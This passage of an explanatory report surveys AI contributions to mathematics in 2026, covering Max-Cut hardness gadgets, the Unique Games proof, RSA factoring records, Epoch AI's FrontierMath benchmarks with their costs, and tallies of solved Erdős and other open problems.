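which is 1 for opposite arrows and 0 for identical ones. Computers can find the highest total score in polynomial time, to any desired accuracy. That total is never less than the largest cut, because arrows restricted to two opposite directions describe an ordinary split. The algorithm then slices through the centre at random, and nodes whose arrows fall on the same side of the slice go on the same side of the cut. An edge at an angle of θ degrees gets cut with probability θ/180.

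In the ring of five, neighbouring arrows end up 144 degrees apart. The total score is 4.52, and a random slice cuts 5 × 0.8 = 4 edges on average, which is the most any cut of this ring can contain. The least favourable angle is about 134 degrees, where an edge scores 0.845 but a random slice cuts it with probability 0.742. The ratio of probability to score at that angle is 0.878, so in every graph the algorithm cuts, on average, at least 87.8 per cent as many edges as the largest cut.

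An approximation limit is a proof that guarantees above a certain level are NP-hard to achieve. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026) notes that, before October 2026, the best such proof for Max-Cut ruled out guarantees above 16/17, or about 0.941. Nobody had proved whether a fast algorithm could guarantee 0.9, for example.

### The gadgets that AlphaEvolve found

The figure of 16/17 comes from a gadget, a small graph that stands in for one piece of another hard problem. Here that problem is a list of equations, each saying whether the sum of three unknown bits is odd or even. It is NP-hard to distinguish lists in which nearly all the equations can hold at once from lists in which only about half can. The reduction replaces each equation with a gadget that adds 8.5 to the largest cut, on average, if the equation holds and 7.5 if it does not. The largest cut is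 then about 8.5 per equation for the first kind of list and 8 for the second, so an algorithm that guaranteed more than 8/8.5, or 16/17, of the largest cut could tell the two kinds of list apart.

Better gadgets give tighter limits, and a gadget is a finite object that a computer can check. Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for a gadget for Max-4-Cut, which allows four sets instead of two. AlphaEvolve found one with 19 nodes, in which some edges weigh up to 1,429 times as much as others. This lowered the limit from 0.9883 to 0.987. People supplied the rest of the proof, which uses this one gadget to prove a theorem about graphs of every size.

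Checking such gadgets takes a lot of computation. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run about 10,000 times faster, which let the search consider larger gadgets. The researchers then checked the final gadgets again with the original, slower program.

They also studied sparse random graphs, where the hard task is to certify that no cut exceeds a given size. Earlier work had used a conjecture to link the difficulty of this task to the existence of certain very regular graphs with unusually large cuts. Computer searches had found examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found some with as many as 163. These graphs and a better algorithm designed by people brought the upper and lower bounds into agreement to the third decimal place. This limit is unusual because it applies to typical instances, although it depends on the conjecture.

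By November 2026, a model could do more of this work itself. Under one researcher's direction, Claude proposed the main ideas for *Improved NP-Hardness of Approximation for Max-3-Cut and for Max-k-Cut with Small k* (2026) and wrote the search programs and the text.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

In a unique game, every node of a graph gets one of R labels, and every edge has a rule that matches each label at one end with exactly one label at the other. For example, the rule for an edge between nodes u and v might require v's label to be u's label plus 3, wrapping around from R to 1. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) gives the formal definition.

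If all the rules can hold at once, finding the labels is easy. We pick a label for one node, use the rules to work out its neighbours' labels and then their neighbours', and try another starting label if we reach a contradiction. This method fails if even a few rules must be broken, because we don't know which ones to ignore. Subhash Khot conjectured in 2002 that it is then very hard to find labels that satisfy even a small fraction of the rules. More precisely, he conjectured that for every small ε, there is a number of labels R for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some labelling satisfies at least 1 − ε of the rules from games where no labelling satisfies more than ε. If ε is 1 per cent, for example, the task is to distinguish games where at least 99 per cent of the rules can hold at once from games where at most 1 per cent can.

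OpenAI released a proof and a Lean version of it on 6 October 2026, along with results on hundreds of other problems. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, describes the key step as a completely new and bizarre code with a recursive construction. She found the paper impossible to read without AI.

Theorists showed in the 2000s that, if the conjecture is true, it is NP-hard to guarantee more than 0.878 of the largest cut. With the conjecture proved, the limit for Max-Cut drops from 0.941 to 0.878, which matches the guarantee of the 1995 algorithm. No fast algorithm can guarantee more for all graphs unless P = NP. According to Moshkovitz, OpenAI's release also contains proofs of the best possible limits for Max-Cut and similar problems that do not use the conjecture.

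The conjecture also implies a stronger limit for the problem of choosing as few nodes as possible so that every edge has at least one chosen end. A simple algorithm repeatedly finds an edge with neither end chosen and chooses both, and its answer is never more than twice the smallest possible. The best NP-hardness result had ruled out only factors below about 1.414. If the conjecture is true, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed factor below 2 unless P = NP.

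In 2008, Prasad Raghavendra proved that, for a large class of problems, any graph on which the arrow method overestimates the answer implies a limit if the conjecture is true. The ring of five gives a limit of 4/4.52, or 0.884, for Max-Cut. For Max-4-Cut, a suitable graph has five nodes with an edge between every pair. Dividing the nodes into four sets cuts at most 9 of the 10 edges, but the corresponding arrow method gives 9.375, which implies a limit of 0.96. This limit is much tighter than the one from AlphaEvolve's 19-node gadget. The larger improvement came from a new idea, although the gadget's proof is far easier to check.

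Human researchers were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that rumours of the AI proof reached Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, on 11 September, and that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result of their own.

OpenAI's models had proved an approximation limit before this one. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which OpenAI released in August 2026, includes a limit for the problem of finding the point of a regular grid closest to a given target in many dimensions. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), the quantum complexity theorist Henry Yuen was struck that the proof needed no assumption like the Unique Games Conjecture.

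### Factoring records without a new method

The factoring records of September 2026 are almost the reverse of the 3SUM result, because the practical record rose a long way while the theory did not change. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from the product is hard, and RSA encryption relies on this. The largest RSA challenge number factored before then had 829 bits, a record set in 2020. PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article "RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260" reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and that Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

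The best known method for ordinary computers at this size is the number field sieve. Its cost for a number N grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{64}{9}\right)^{1/3}(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

By this formula, an 862-bit number should take about 2.6 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and an 896-bit number about 2.6 times as much again. The 896-bit record therefore needed nearly seven times the computation of the 829-bit one, which better software and spare hardware could supply. A 1,024-bit number would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit one. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

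### What still stands

P versus NP is still open, and a November 2026 Yam News report lists it among the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not establish that P equals NP. A polynomial running time such as $n^3$ can be written as $2^{3\log_2 n}$, so for a billion variables the exponent of 2 is about 90. For the new satisfiability algorithms, ignoring constants, that exponent is in the hundreds of millions.

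The approximation limits also depend on whether P equals NP. If it does, a fast algorithm could find the largest cut exactly, and the limit of 0.878 would disappear. Most theorists consider this very unlikely, but no one has ruled it out, so even the Unique Games proof does not give an unconditional limit on what computers can do.

Like NP-hardness, these limits concern fast algorithms and the worst instances. A program can still find the largest cut in most graphs that people have in practice, or in all of them by running for longer. The 1995 algorithm often does much better than 0.878, as on the ring of five. A solver that levels off at 95 per cent of the best known cut on some benchmark has therefore not run into the Unique Games limit. NP-hardness also can't explain why neural networks did worse than conventional solvers on FrontierCO's maps, since they were all solving the same problem.

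## Open problems attempted under a fixed budget

Most of the AI results described so far are successes that somebody chose to announce. The announcements rarely include the number of other problems the same model failed to solve, so nobody can use them to calculate a success rate or compare it across models.

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao described four shortcomings in the evidence on AI and open problems, which Adamczewski and Bloom list in *FrontierMath Erdős*. People announce successes but not failures. They often leave out the number of attempts and the cost. They don't publish their prompts, so a skilled mathematician may have steered the model. Part of a solution may already be in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that nobody systematically gives different models the same problems, so we don't know the earliest model that could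 have found a given result.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the model had instead found existing papers unknown to Thomas Bloom, who maintains the database of these problems. Weil deleted the post. Announcements can also make a new model look more exceptional than it is. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by its model Astra. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, reports that the older models Sol and Fable then proved one of these results in ordinary chat sessions, though by then people knew the problem was within reach.

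Two mathematicians, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, compiled a database of AI attempts at Erdős problems to try to count the failures as well as the successes. The Decoder reported a success rate of 1 to 2 per cent when GPT-5.2 Pro was new, with most of the successes on easier problems. Because the database records other people's attempts, its creators could not fix the problems or the budget in advance. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, has built two benchmarks that fix both in advance.

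### FrontierMath: Open Problems

The first benchmark started as a pilot with 14 problems and grew to 50 in July 2026. Working mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board of three reviewed them. Each problem has a generator–verifier gap, meaning that a solution is hard to find but a computer can check it with little computation. Epoch AI wrote a separate verifier for every problem. If a problem requires a construction for every size, the model submits a program, and the verifier runs it at sizes for which nobody knows a construction.

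Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* sorts the problems into four tiers by how much a solution would matter to mathematicians. The examples in the table come from Epoch AI's pilot announcement, *FrontierMath*.

| Tier | Who would care about a solution | Example from the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Specialists; at least two teams have tried, and the problem is at least ten years old | Build graphs that avoid certain patterns of triangles |
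| Solid result | A strong researcher would be happy to publish work like this regularly | Build special algebraic surfaces with any number of singular points |
| Major advance | Most people in a broad area such as number theory | Find a polynomial whose symmetries form a group called M23 |
| Breakthrough | Most mathematicians in any area | Decide by computer whether changing one crossing unties a knot |

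The mathematicians who proposed the pilot problems also estimated their difficulty. They thought between two and a hundred people had seriously attempted each problem. They guessed that the best-placed expert would need from a week to ten years of full-time work for an even chance of solving one, though many warned that these guesses might be worthless.

Some of the problems probably have no solution of the required form, and a verifier cannot show which ones. Epoch AI estimates the share at 10 to 40 per cent, or 5 to 20 of the 50. A perfect solver would therefore level off at a number of solutions between 30 and 45 that nobody would know in advance.

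Epoch AI runs each new leading model four times per problem. A run can produce up to a million tokens, and the model can write programs and search the web. Because a later model could look up a published solution, Epoch AI retires solved problems and gives no percentage scores, so the benchmark cannot provide a curve of scores by model. Epoch AI intended the benchmark to provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI results in mathematics, and the list of problems does that. But in June 2026 the group stopped showing on its website which models had failed on which problems.

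### The hypergraph problem

The first problem solved was about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with a list of groups of those points. In this problem, every point must be in at least one group, and for any selection of groups, at most n points may lie in exactly one of the selected groups. The aim is to use as many points as possible.

For n = 2, three points are possible, with the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Picking one group gives a count of 2. Picking both also gives 2, because point 2 then lies in both groups and doesn't count. The known construction allowed $k_n$ points, where $k_1 = 1$ and

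$$k_n = \lfloor n/2 \rfloor + k_{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor} + k_{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}.$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down. This gives 3 points for n = 2, 8 for n = 4 and 48 for n = 16. The task was to write a program that beats $k_n$ by a constant factor, and the improvement had to appear by n = 15.

The problem came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had since tried several times to solve it and failed. In an early version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had made serious attempts and that an expert would need one to three months to solve it. He was at least 95 per cent sure a solution existed.

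In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, and Brian confirmed it. He had wondered about the same approach, but it had seemed hard to work out. He told Epoch AI that the solution removes an inefficiency in the old construction. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Geby Jaff elicited another solution soon afterwards.

Epoch AI then gave six other models four attempts each at the problem. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved it once. Three slightly older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never solved it. If all six had the same chance of success, the five successes would all go to the newer three only about 2 per cent of the time, so the newer models were probably better at this problem. The results are much weaker evidence about any single model, because one that solves the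 problem in a quarter of its attempts will still fail four times in a row about 32 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark on 31 July because it was not notable enough, regardless of the AI solution's merits. The problem would also fail the ten-year age requirement for the lowest tier. The solution was new mathematics, but it does not count towards the 50 problems.

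### Deciding what counts as an AI solution

The tally of solved problems depends on how Epoch AI divides credit between people and models. At first, it counted a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. In August 2026, it credited humans with solving the M23 problem, which the pilot had listed as a major advance, because one member of the team said there was no clear boundary between the human and AI reasoning. A day later it credited AI with the Hadamard matrix of order 668, but only provisionally, because the team had not yet explained who contributed what.

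In September, Epoch AI added a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing a model but would probably not have solved without it. It applied the label to several problems and suggested counting them as AI solutions when comparing only two categories, human and AI. Relabeling can therefore raise the number of AI solutions even if no new problems are solved.

The number of problems in the benchmark also changes. Epoch AI removed the knot problem, its original example of a breakthrough, because the verifier might have missed correct solutions. It later removed another problem after losing confidence that there was a counterexample small enough for the verifier to check. A lack of solutions in the top tier may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to write verifiers for such problems.

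### Choosing 68 Erdős problems

Most open problems call for a proof, not an object that a program can check. Epoch AI's second benchmark, presented in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026), covers such problems by requiring proofs in Lean. It contains 68 conjectures that Erdős posed or studied. Bloom's website listed 1,217 Erdős problems, of which 652 were still open.

Erdős problems vary widely in difficulty. Many of those that AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques. Bloom therefore chose the open problems he found most difficult and interesting. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By his rough estimate, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this standard by August 2026.

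The choice of problems reflects one person's taste. Seven of them concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. A single new idea about these sets might solve several of the problems at once and raise a model's score by up to ten percentage points, though Bloom would be surprised if one idea solved all seven. The list also includes three versions of one question about colouring the plane, one for each possible answer (5, 6 or 7 colours), so a proof of one version would disprove the other two.

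A model can solve a task by proving or disproving the conjecture, so a false conjecture is still solvable. This avoids most of the uncertainty in the first benchmark about which problems are solvable. The exception is a conjecture that cannot be proved or disproved from Lean's axioms.

Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can run programs, use a computer algebra system and delegate tasks to copies of itself. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers from 2022 or earlier. A program called Comparator checks the final proof in a separate environment. The statement and definitions must match the originals exactly, so a model cannot succeed by redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. Comparator also allows only Lean's standard axioms and replays the whole proof.

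### Two solutions out of 68

Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on the 68 conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. Its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, the older GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none.

Astra's score would have been three without a later correction for price. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the researchers used those of GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Astra's unsuccessful attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each instead of $300. Astra resolved one conjecture at a cost of $405, so the researchers excluded it from the score. The correction is fair to the other models, but it cannot show how Astra would have worked if its budget display had been accurate.

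Plotted by release date, these scores stay at zero and then rise slightly at the end. Two successes are too few to establish that pattern, because a model with a true success rate of 3 per cent on such problems would solve none of 68 about one time in eight. The scores also don't count partial progress, so a model that proves nine-tenths of a theorem gets the same zero as one that gives up.

### The extra attempts

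The researchers reran Astra on most of the problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the setup. Across these runs and the main one, it solved five conjectures at least once. The numbers in the first column are from Bloom's website.

| Problem | Subject | Result | Attempts solved | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405, $1,384 |
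| 74 | Colouring graphs that are nearly two-sided | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Graphs that must contain every tree of a given size | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of positive integers whose subsets all have different sums. {1, 2, 4, 8} is one such set, and {3, 5, 6, 7} is another with a smaller largest member. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Powers of two give a fraction of 0.5, and the best earlier construction gave about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by proving that the fraction can be arbitrarily small. The proof does not establish how many numbers are needed to reach a given fraction,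 but Adamczewski and Bloom expect that more work could.

Problem 74 is about graphs that are close to bipartite, meaning that their nodes can be divided into two sides so that almost every edge runs between them. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that giving linked nodes different colours in such a graph could still take infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of exceptional edges in each finite part grows with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colours are enough when this number grows slowly enough.

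In problem 126, we take n different whole numbers, add every pair and list the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the sums 3, 4 and 5, which give the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán had proved that the list has at least a constant times log n primes, and Erdős wanted a bound that grows faster. Astra raised the bound to a constant times √n. Ignoring the constants, the bound for a million numbers goes from about 14 to 1,000.

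Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture, dates from 1962. It says that a graph with n nodes and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k nodes, where n is at least k. For k = 3, this means that more than n/2 edges must include two that share a node. Astra's proof is short. It puts the nodes in every possible order and, for each order, counts the nodes linked to the first one. For a graph with m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the graph does not contain the tree, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives

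$$m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2},$$

so any graph with more edges must contain the tree.

Problem 571 concerns the largest number of edges that a graph with n nodes can have without containing a given bipartite pattern. This number often grows like a power of n, and the question was whether every fraction from 1 up to, but not including, 2 occurs as the exponent for some pattern. Astra proved that it does. Bloom considers this the hardest of the five proofs and expects mathematicians will need time to work out how it relates to earlier research.

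Another 56 conjectures remained unsolved after two to five completed attempts each, 172 attempts in total. Success was therefore concentrated in a few problems. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, always for less than $300, so its score of two at that budget was probably not luck. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom identified three distinct arguments among the six solutions to problem 74, and three among the four solutions to problem 126.

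Only some attempts at Problems 1, 548 and 571 succeeded, and each success cost at least $300. A budget of $650 would have covered at least one successful attempt at each problem, so a modest increase in the spending limit could more than double the score.

### What a solution costs

At $300 per attempt, the main run comes to roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of the two solutions. The pricing mistake raised the actual bill to about $37,000, or around $12,000 per solution if we count the $405 disproof as a third.

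All the attempts cost more than $220,000, an average of at least $44,000 for each of the five conjectures solved. Spending eleven times as much raised the number solved from two to five. These figures don't establish a scaling law for inference budget, because the researchers changed the setup between attempts and tried some problems more often than others. The researchers suggest a systematic study of budgets and repeated attempts as future work.

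The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600, or 2 per cent of the total. Anyone who had known which attempts would succeed could have solved all five problems for about $1,600. The other 98 per cent went on attempts that produced no accepted proof, a cost that announcements of successful results usually leave out.

### Seventeen solved by the end of October

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page. The total includes Epoch AI's own five. Many of the others came in OpenAI's October release, which contained more than 700 proofs by Epoch AI's count.

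The 3 per cent solved is one model's score under a fixed budget, so it is not comparable with the 25 per cent solved two months later, which includes every method, any number of attempts and any amount of human help. OpenAI used a different internal model, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly converts this to between $100 and $1,000. Astra's successful attempts cost a similar amount, but OpenAI's average is over results, so it excludes failed attempts.

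At least a quarter of the problems that Bloom considered among the hardest could be solved with the methods of autumn 2026, so Astra's 3 per cent did not indicate a lasting limit.

The new solutions will complicate future comparisons because later models may have been trained on them. The models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had no training data from after June 2026, so they could not have learned any of these solutions. Epoch AI can exclude the solved problems, but that would leave 51 conjectures that no attempt has solved. A better model could then score a lower percentage than an older one scored on the full set, so Epoch AI plans to compare all models on the same remaining problems.

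### The burden of formal proofs

A Lean proof must spell out every step that is not already in Lean's library, while a paper can cite earlier work. An OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture in an 18-page proof, this one about how many pairs of points in the plane can be one unit apart. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof uses a deep theorem the library did not contain. The hypergraph result took only about 6,300 lines, according to Reservoir's *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*.

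A model with a correct argument could therefore exhaust its budget while writing it in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their scores may greatly underestimate mathematical ability for this reason. The effect probably varies between fields, since Lean's library covers some much better than others. The benchmark also gives no credit for showing that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, which mathematicians would often regard as the best available answer for now.

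Solutions cost far less in a test that didn't require formal proofs. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and human experts graded the answers. GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36 in total. ProofCouncil, a system that runs Astra with much more computation, solved nine for $1,888. Astra cost about $5 per solution, compared with $10,000 on the Erdős problems. Formalisation may explain some of the difference, but First Proof's problems were also known to have fairly short solutions.

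### Other sets of open problems

HorizonMath, which Adamczewski and Bloom compare with their own benchmark, has 101 problems that a program can check. Some ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a long decimal. A solved example of this kind is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which is about 1.6449 and exactly π²/6. A formula passes if its value agrees with the decimal to high precision. Such agreement is strong evidence but not proof, and a model could also pass by submitting the decimal itself. HorizonMath uses a language model to reject such submissions, so the score depends on that model's judgement.

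OEIS Open uses Lean instead. Its 492 conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, and a program translated them into formal statements. The set is much larger than Bloom's, but nobody has established how much most of its conjectures matter. In Adamczewski's tests on it, neither the library of papers nor the more elaborate agent improved on a simple agent with few tools.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had earlier run a formal proof search on all 353 statements about Erdős problems that volunteers had written in Lean by then. Adamczewski and Bloom report that it settled nine, or 2.5 per cent. The nine statements belong to seven problems, because some are parts or variants of the same question. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved. For one of the other three, the answer depended on what Erdős had meant by "density".

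The success rates on Erdős problems would look almost flat if plotted against time, at 1 to 2 per cent in the early database, 2.5 per cent in the formal search and 3 per cent for Astra. But the early successes were mostly on easier problems, and volunteers had chosen the 353 statements without regard to their importance, whereas Bloom picked his 68 for their difficulty. Models can improve a lot while their success rate barely changes if the problems keep getting harder, so measuring the improvement requires testing different models on the same problems.

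## How many open problems were solved in 2026, and out of how many attempted

Success rates on Erdős problems stayed at a few per cent through most of 2026, yet the number of solved problems seems to jump when plotted by date. Better models could cause such a jump, but so could more attempts, the publication of many results on one day, or a shift to problems that nobody had looked at for decades.

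### What the Erdős site recorded

Thomas Bloom's website has the longest record. He started it in 2023, wondering whether modern techniques could solve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones. The figures below come mostly from Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

| Date | What the figure counts | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | Changes from open to solved | 111 |
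| 31 October 2025 | Open, out of 1,105 listed | 685 |
| January 2026 | New solutions from a sweep of 700 listed problems | 4 or 5 |
| May 2026 | Statements settled by a formal proof search, out of 353 | 9 |
| August 2026 | Open, out of 1,217 listed | 652 |

The first row averages about 5.6 changes a month, some of which only recorded a proof that was already years old. Between October 2025 and August 2026, the number of solved problems rose by 145, or roughly 15 a month. But Bloom also added 112 problems, and the number of open problems fell by only 33. If he removed and reopened none, between 33 and 145 problems changed from open to solved, depending on how many of the new entries were already solved when he added them. That is 3 to 15 a month, which could be a slowdown or as much as 2.6 times the first row's rate, so the site's totals don't establish a jump before August 2026.

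The first contributions from AI were largely literature searches. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used the model to update the database. Among other things, the model found published partial progress on ten problems. Sawhney and Sellke note that mathematicians had wasted a fair amount of effort on problems that were already solved.

On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who later got the hypergraph solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, posted what they believed was the first Erdős problem solved by a language model alone. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in a 1977 paper. On 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728, a question about divisibility, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told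 it a problem was open, so they presented this one as easier than it was.

In the same month, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had systematically run Gemini on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open, with experts evaluating the promising answers. The team found solutions to 13 of them. Quanta Magazine counts four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten, while *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts five and eight. A single solution that looked new and later turned up in an older paper would account for the difference. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. Counting only new solutions, the share is 0.6 or 0.7 per cent.

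For most of the other early solutions, there is no count of how many problems were attempted. Bloom was surprised that these solutions came mainly from hobbyists and undergraduates using public chatbots rather than from the companies with stronger internal models.

### The unit distance problem

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives many such pairs if its spacing allows many different steps of length 1. With a spacing of 1/5, a point in the middle of a large grid has 12 others at distance 1. Four are five steps away along one axis, and eight are three steps away along one axis and four along the other. A spacing of 1/65 gives 36, but a spacing of 1/3 gives only four. This is because, if we write the point (a, b) as the complex number a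 + bi, the prime factors of 65 can themselves be factored, 5 into (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), whereas 3 cannot. Each prime that factors this way adds more steps of length 1, but the gain is slow because finer grids need many more points to be even one unit wide. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model used algebraic number theory, which studies larger number systems of this kind. Numbers in the systems it used need more than two coordinates, so a block of them forms a high-dimensional grid. Flattening that grid onto the plane can give far more unit distances than a square grid with the same number of points.

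The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, then used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

This result adds one to a chart of solved Erdős problems, the same as problem 728. A count that treats them alike is little evidence of whether AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians care about. The Erdős list also covers only part of mathematics, and it is unusually visible. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of claims that AI helped solve open problems, lists 50 cases, 14 of which are explicitly Erdős problems.

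### The most-discussed problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) allows for importance by ranking open problems in all of mathematics by how often papers mention them, then counting how many of the top 100 were resolved. In the six months before early December 2026, 32 were resolved. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four. Those 34 years averaged less than one a year, so the recent pace is at least 70 times as high. The best known of the recent results is the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models in November.

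This jump is real, and at half-yearly resolution it doesn't depend on exact publication dates. But it reflects what people and AI achieved together, since djbinder attributes the recent wave both to AI systems and to people who relied heavily on them.

In the same analysis, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. This is evidence against the common explanation that AI succeeds mainly where there is an object to search for. A counterexample is often such an object, so if that explanation were right, counterexamples should have made up a larger share of the AI results than of the human ones.

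The comparison is imperfect because counterexamples and searchable objects are not the same thing. The Hadamard matrix of order 668 supports a conjecture, but a program could search for it and check it. The unit distance result is a counterexample, but no finite search would have found it, because it needs ever larger sets of points and a proof that covers them all. Still, Adamczewski and Bloom note that most open problems call for a general proof, so a method limited to checkable objects could hardly have resolved a third of the most-discussed ones.

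### 372 problems out of about 4,000

The largest single addition to the count came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. OpenAI said its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The counts below are calculated from shares reported by Leech and colleagues.

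| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any result on the problem | 372 | 9.3% |
| The problem fully solved | about 234 | 5.9% |
| A complete proof in Lean | about 156 | 3.9% |

In another 27 per cent of the 372, the model solved special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 within four days.

Some of the 372 results are connected. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. That proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Another result proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, and four other papers in the collection cite it.

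About a fifth of the problems are in the fields closest to combinatorial search. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists 40 in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. One example is the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. A textbook method splits the list in half and takes about $2^{0.5n}$ steps, while the new algorithm takes about $2^{0.49n}$. For 100 numbers, that is half as many steps, ignoring constant factors. Counterexamples are again a small share of the results, at 78 of 372, or 21 per cent.

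Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. If each failed attempt cost as much as an average success, very roughly $100 to $1,000, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $11,000 per result. Failed attempts may well have run longer, and costs also varied widely around the average. The theorem about the zeta function did not come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than the usual three hours of computing.

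How OpenAI chose the problems matters as much as how many there were. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton objected that the company had not shared fundamental information about how it selected problems or its failure rates. The figure of 4,000 partly addresses his objection, but it is not broken down by field or difficulty, and OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

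### Why an earlier success rate was higher

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had reported a success rate of 45 per cent in an earlier announcement. The rate could fall from 45 to 9 per cent without the model getting worse, if a smaller share of the problems suited it. Suppose a model solves 45 per cent of the problems that suit it and 1 per cent of all others. It would score 45 per cent on a set made up only of suitable problems, and just over 9 per cent on a set where 19 per cent of the problems are suitable. Anyone who tries promising problems first and adds less promising ones later will see the success rate fall while the number of solutions rises.

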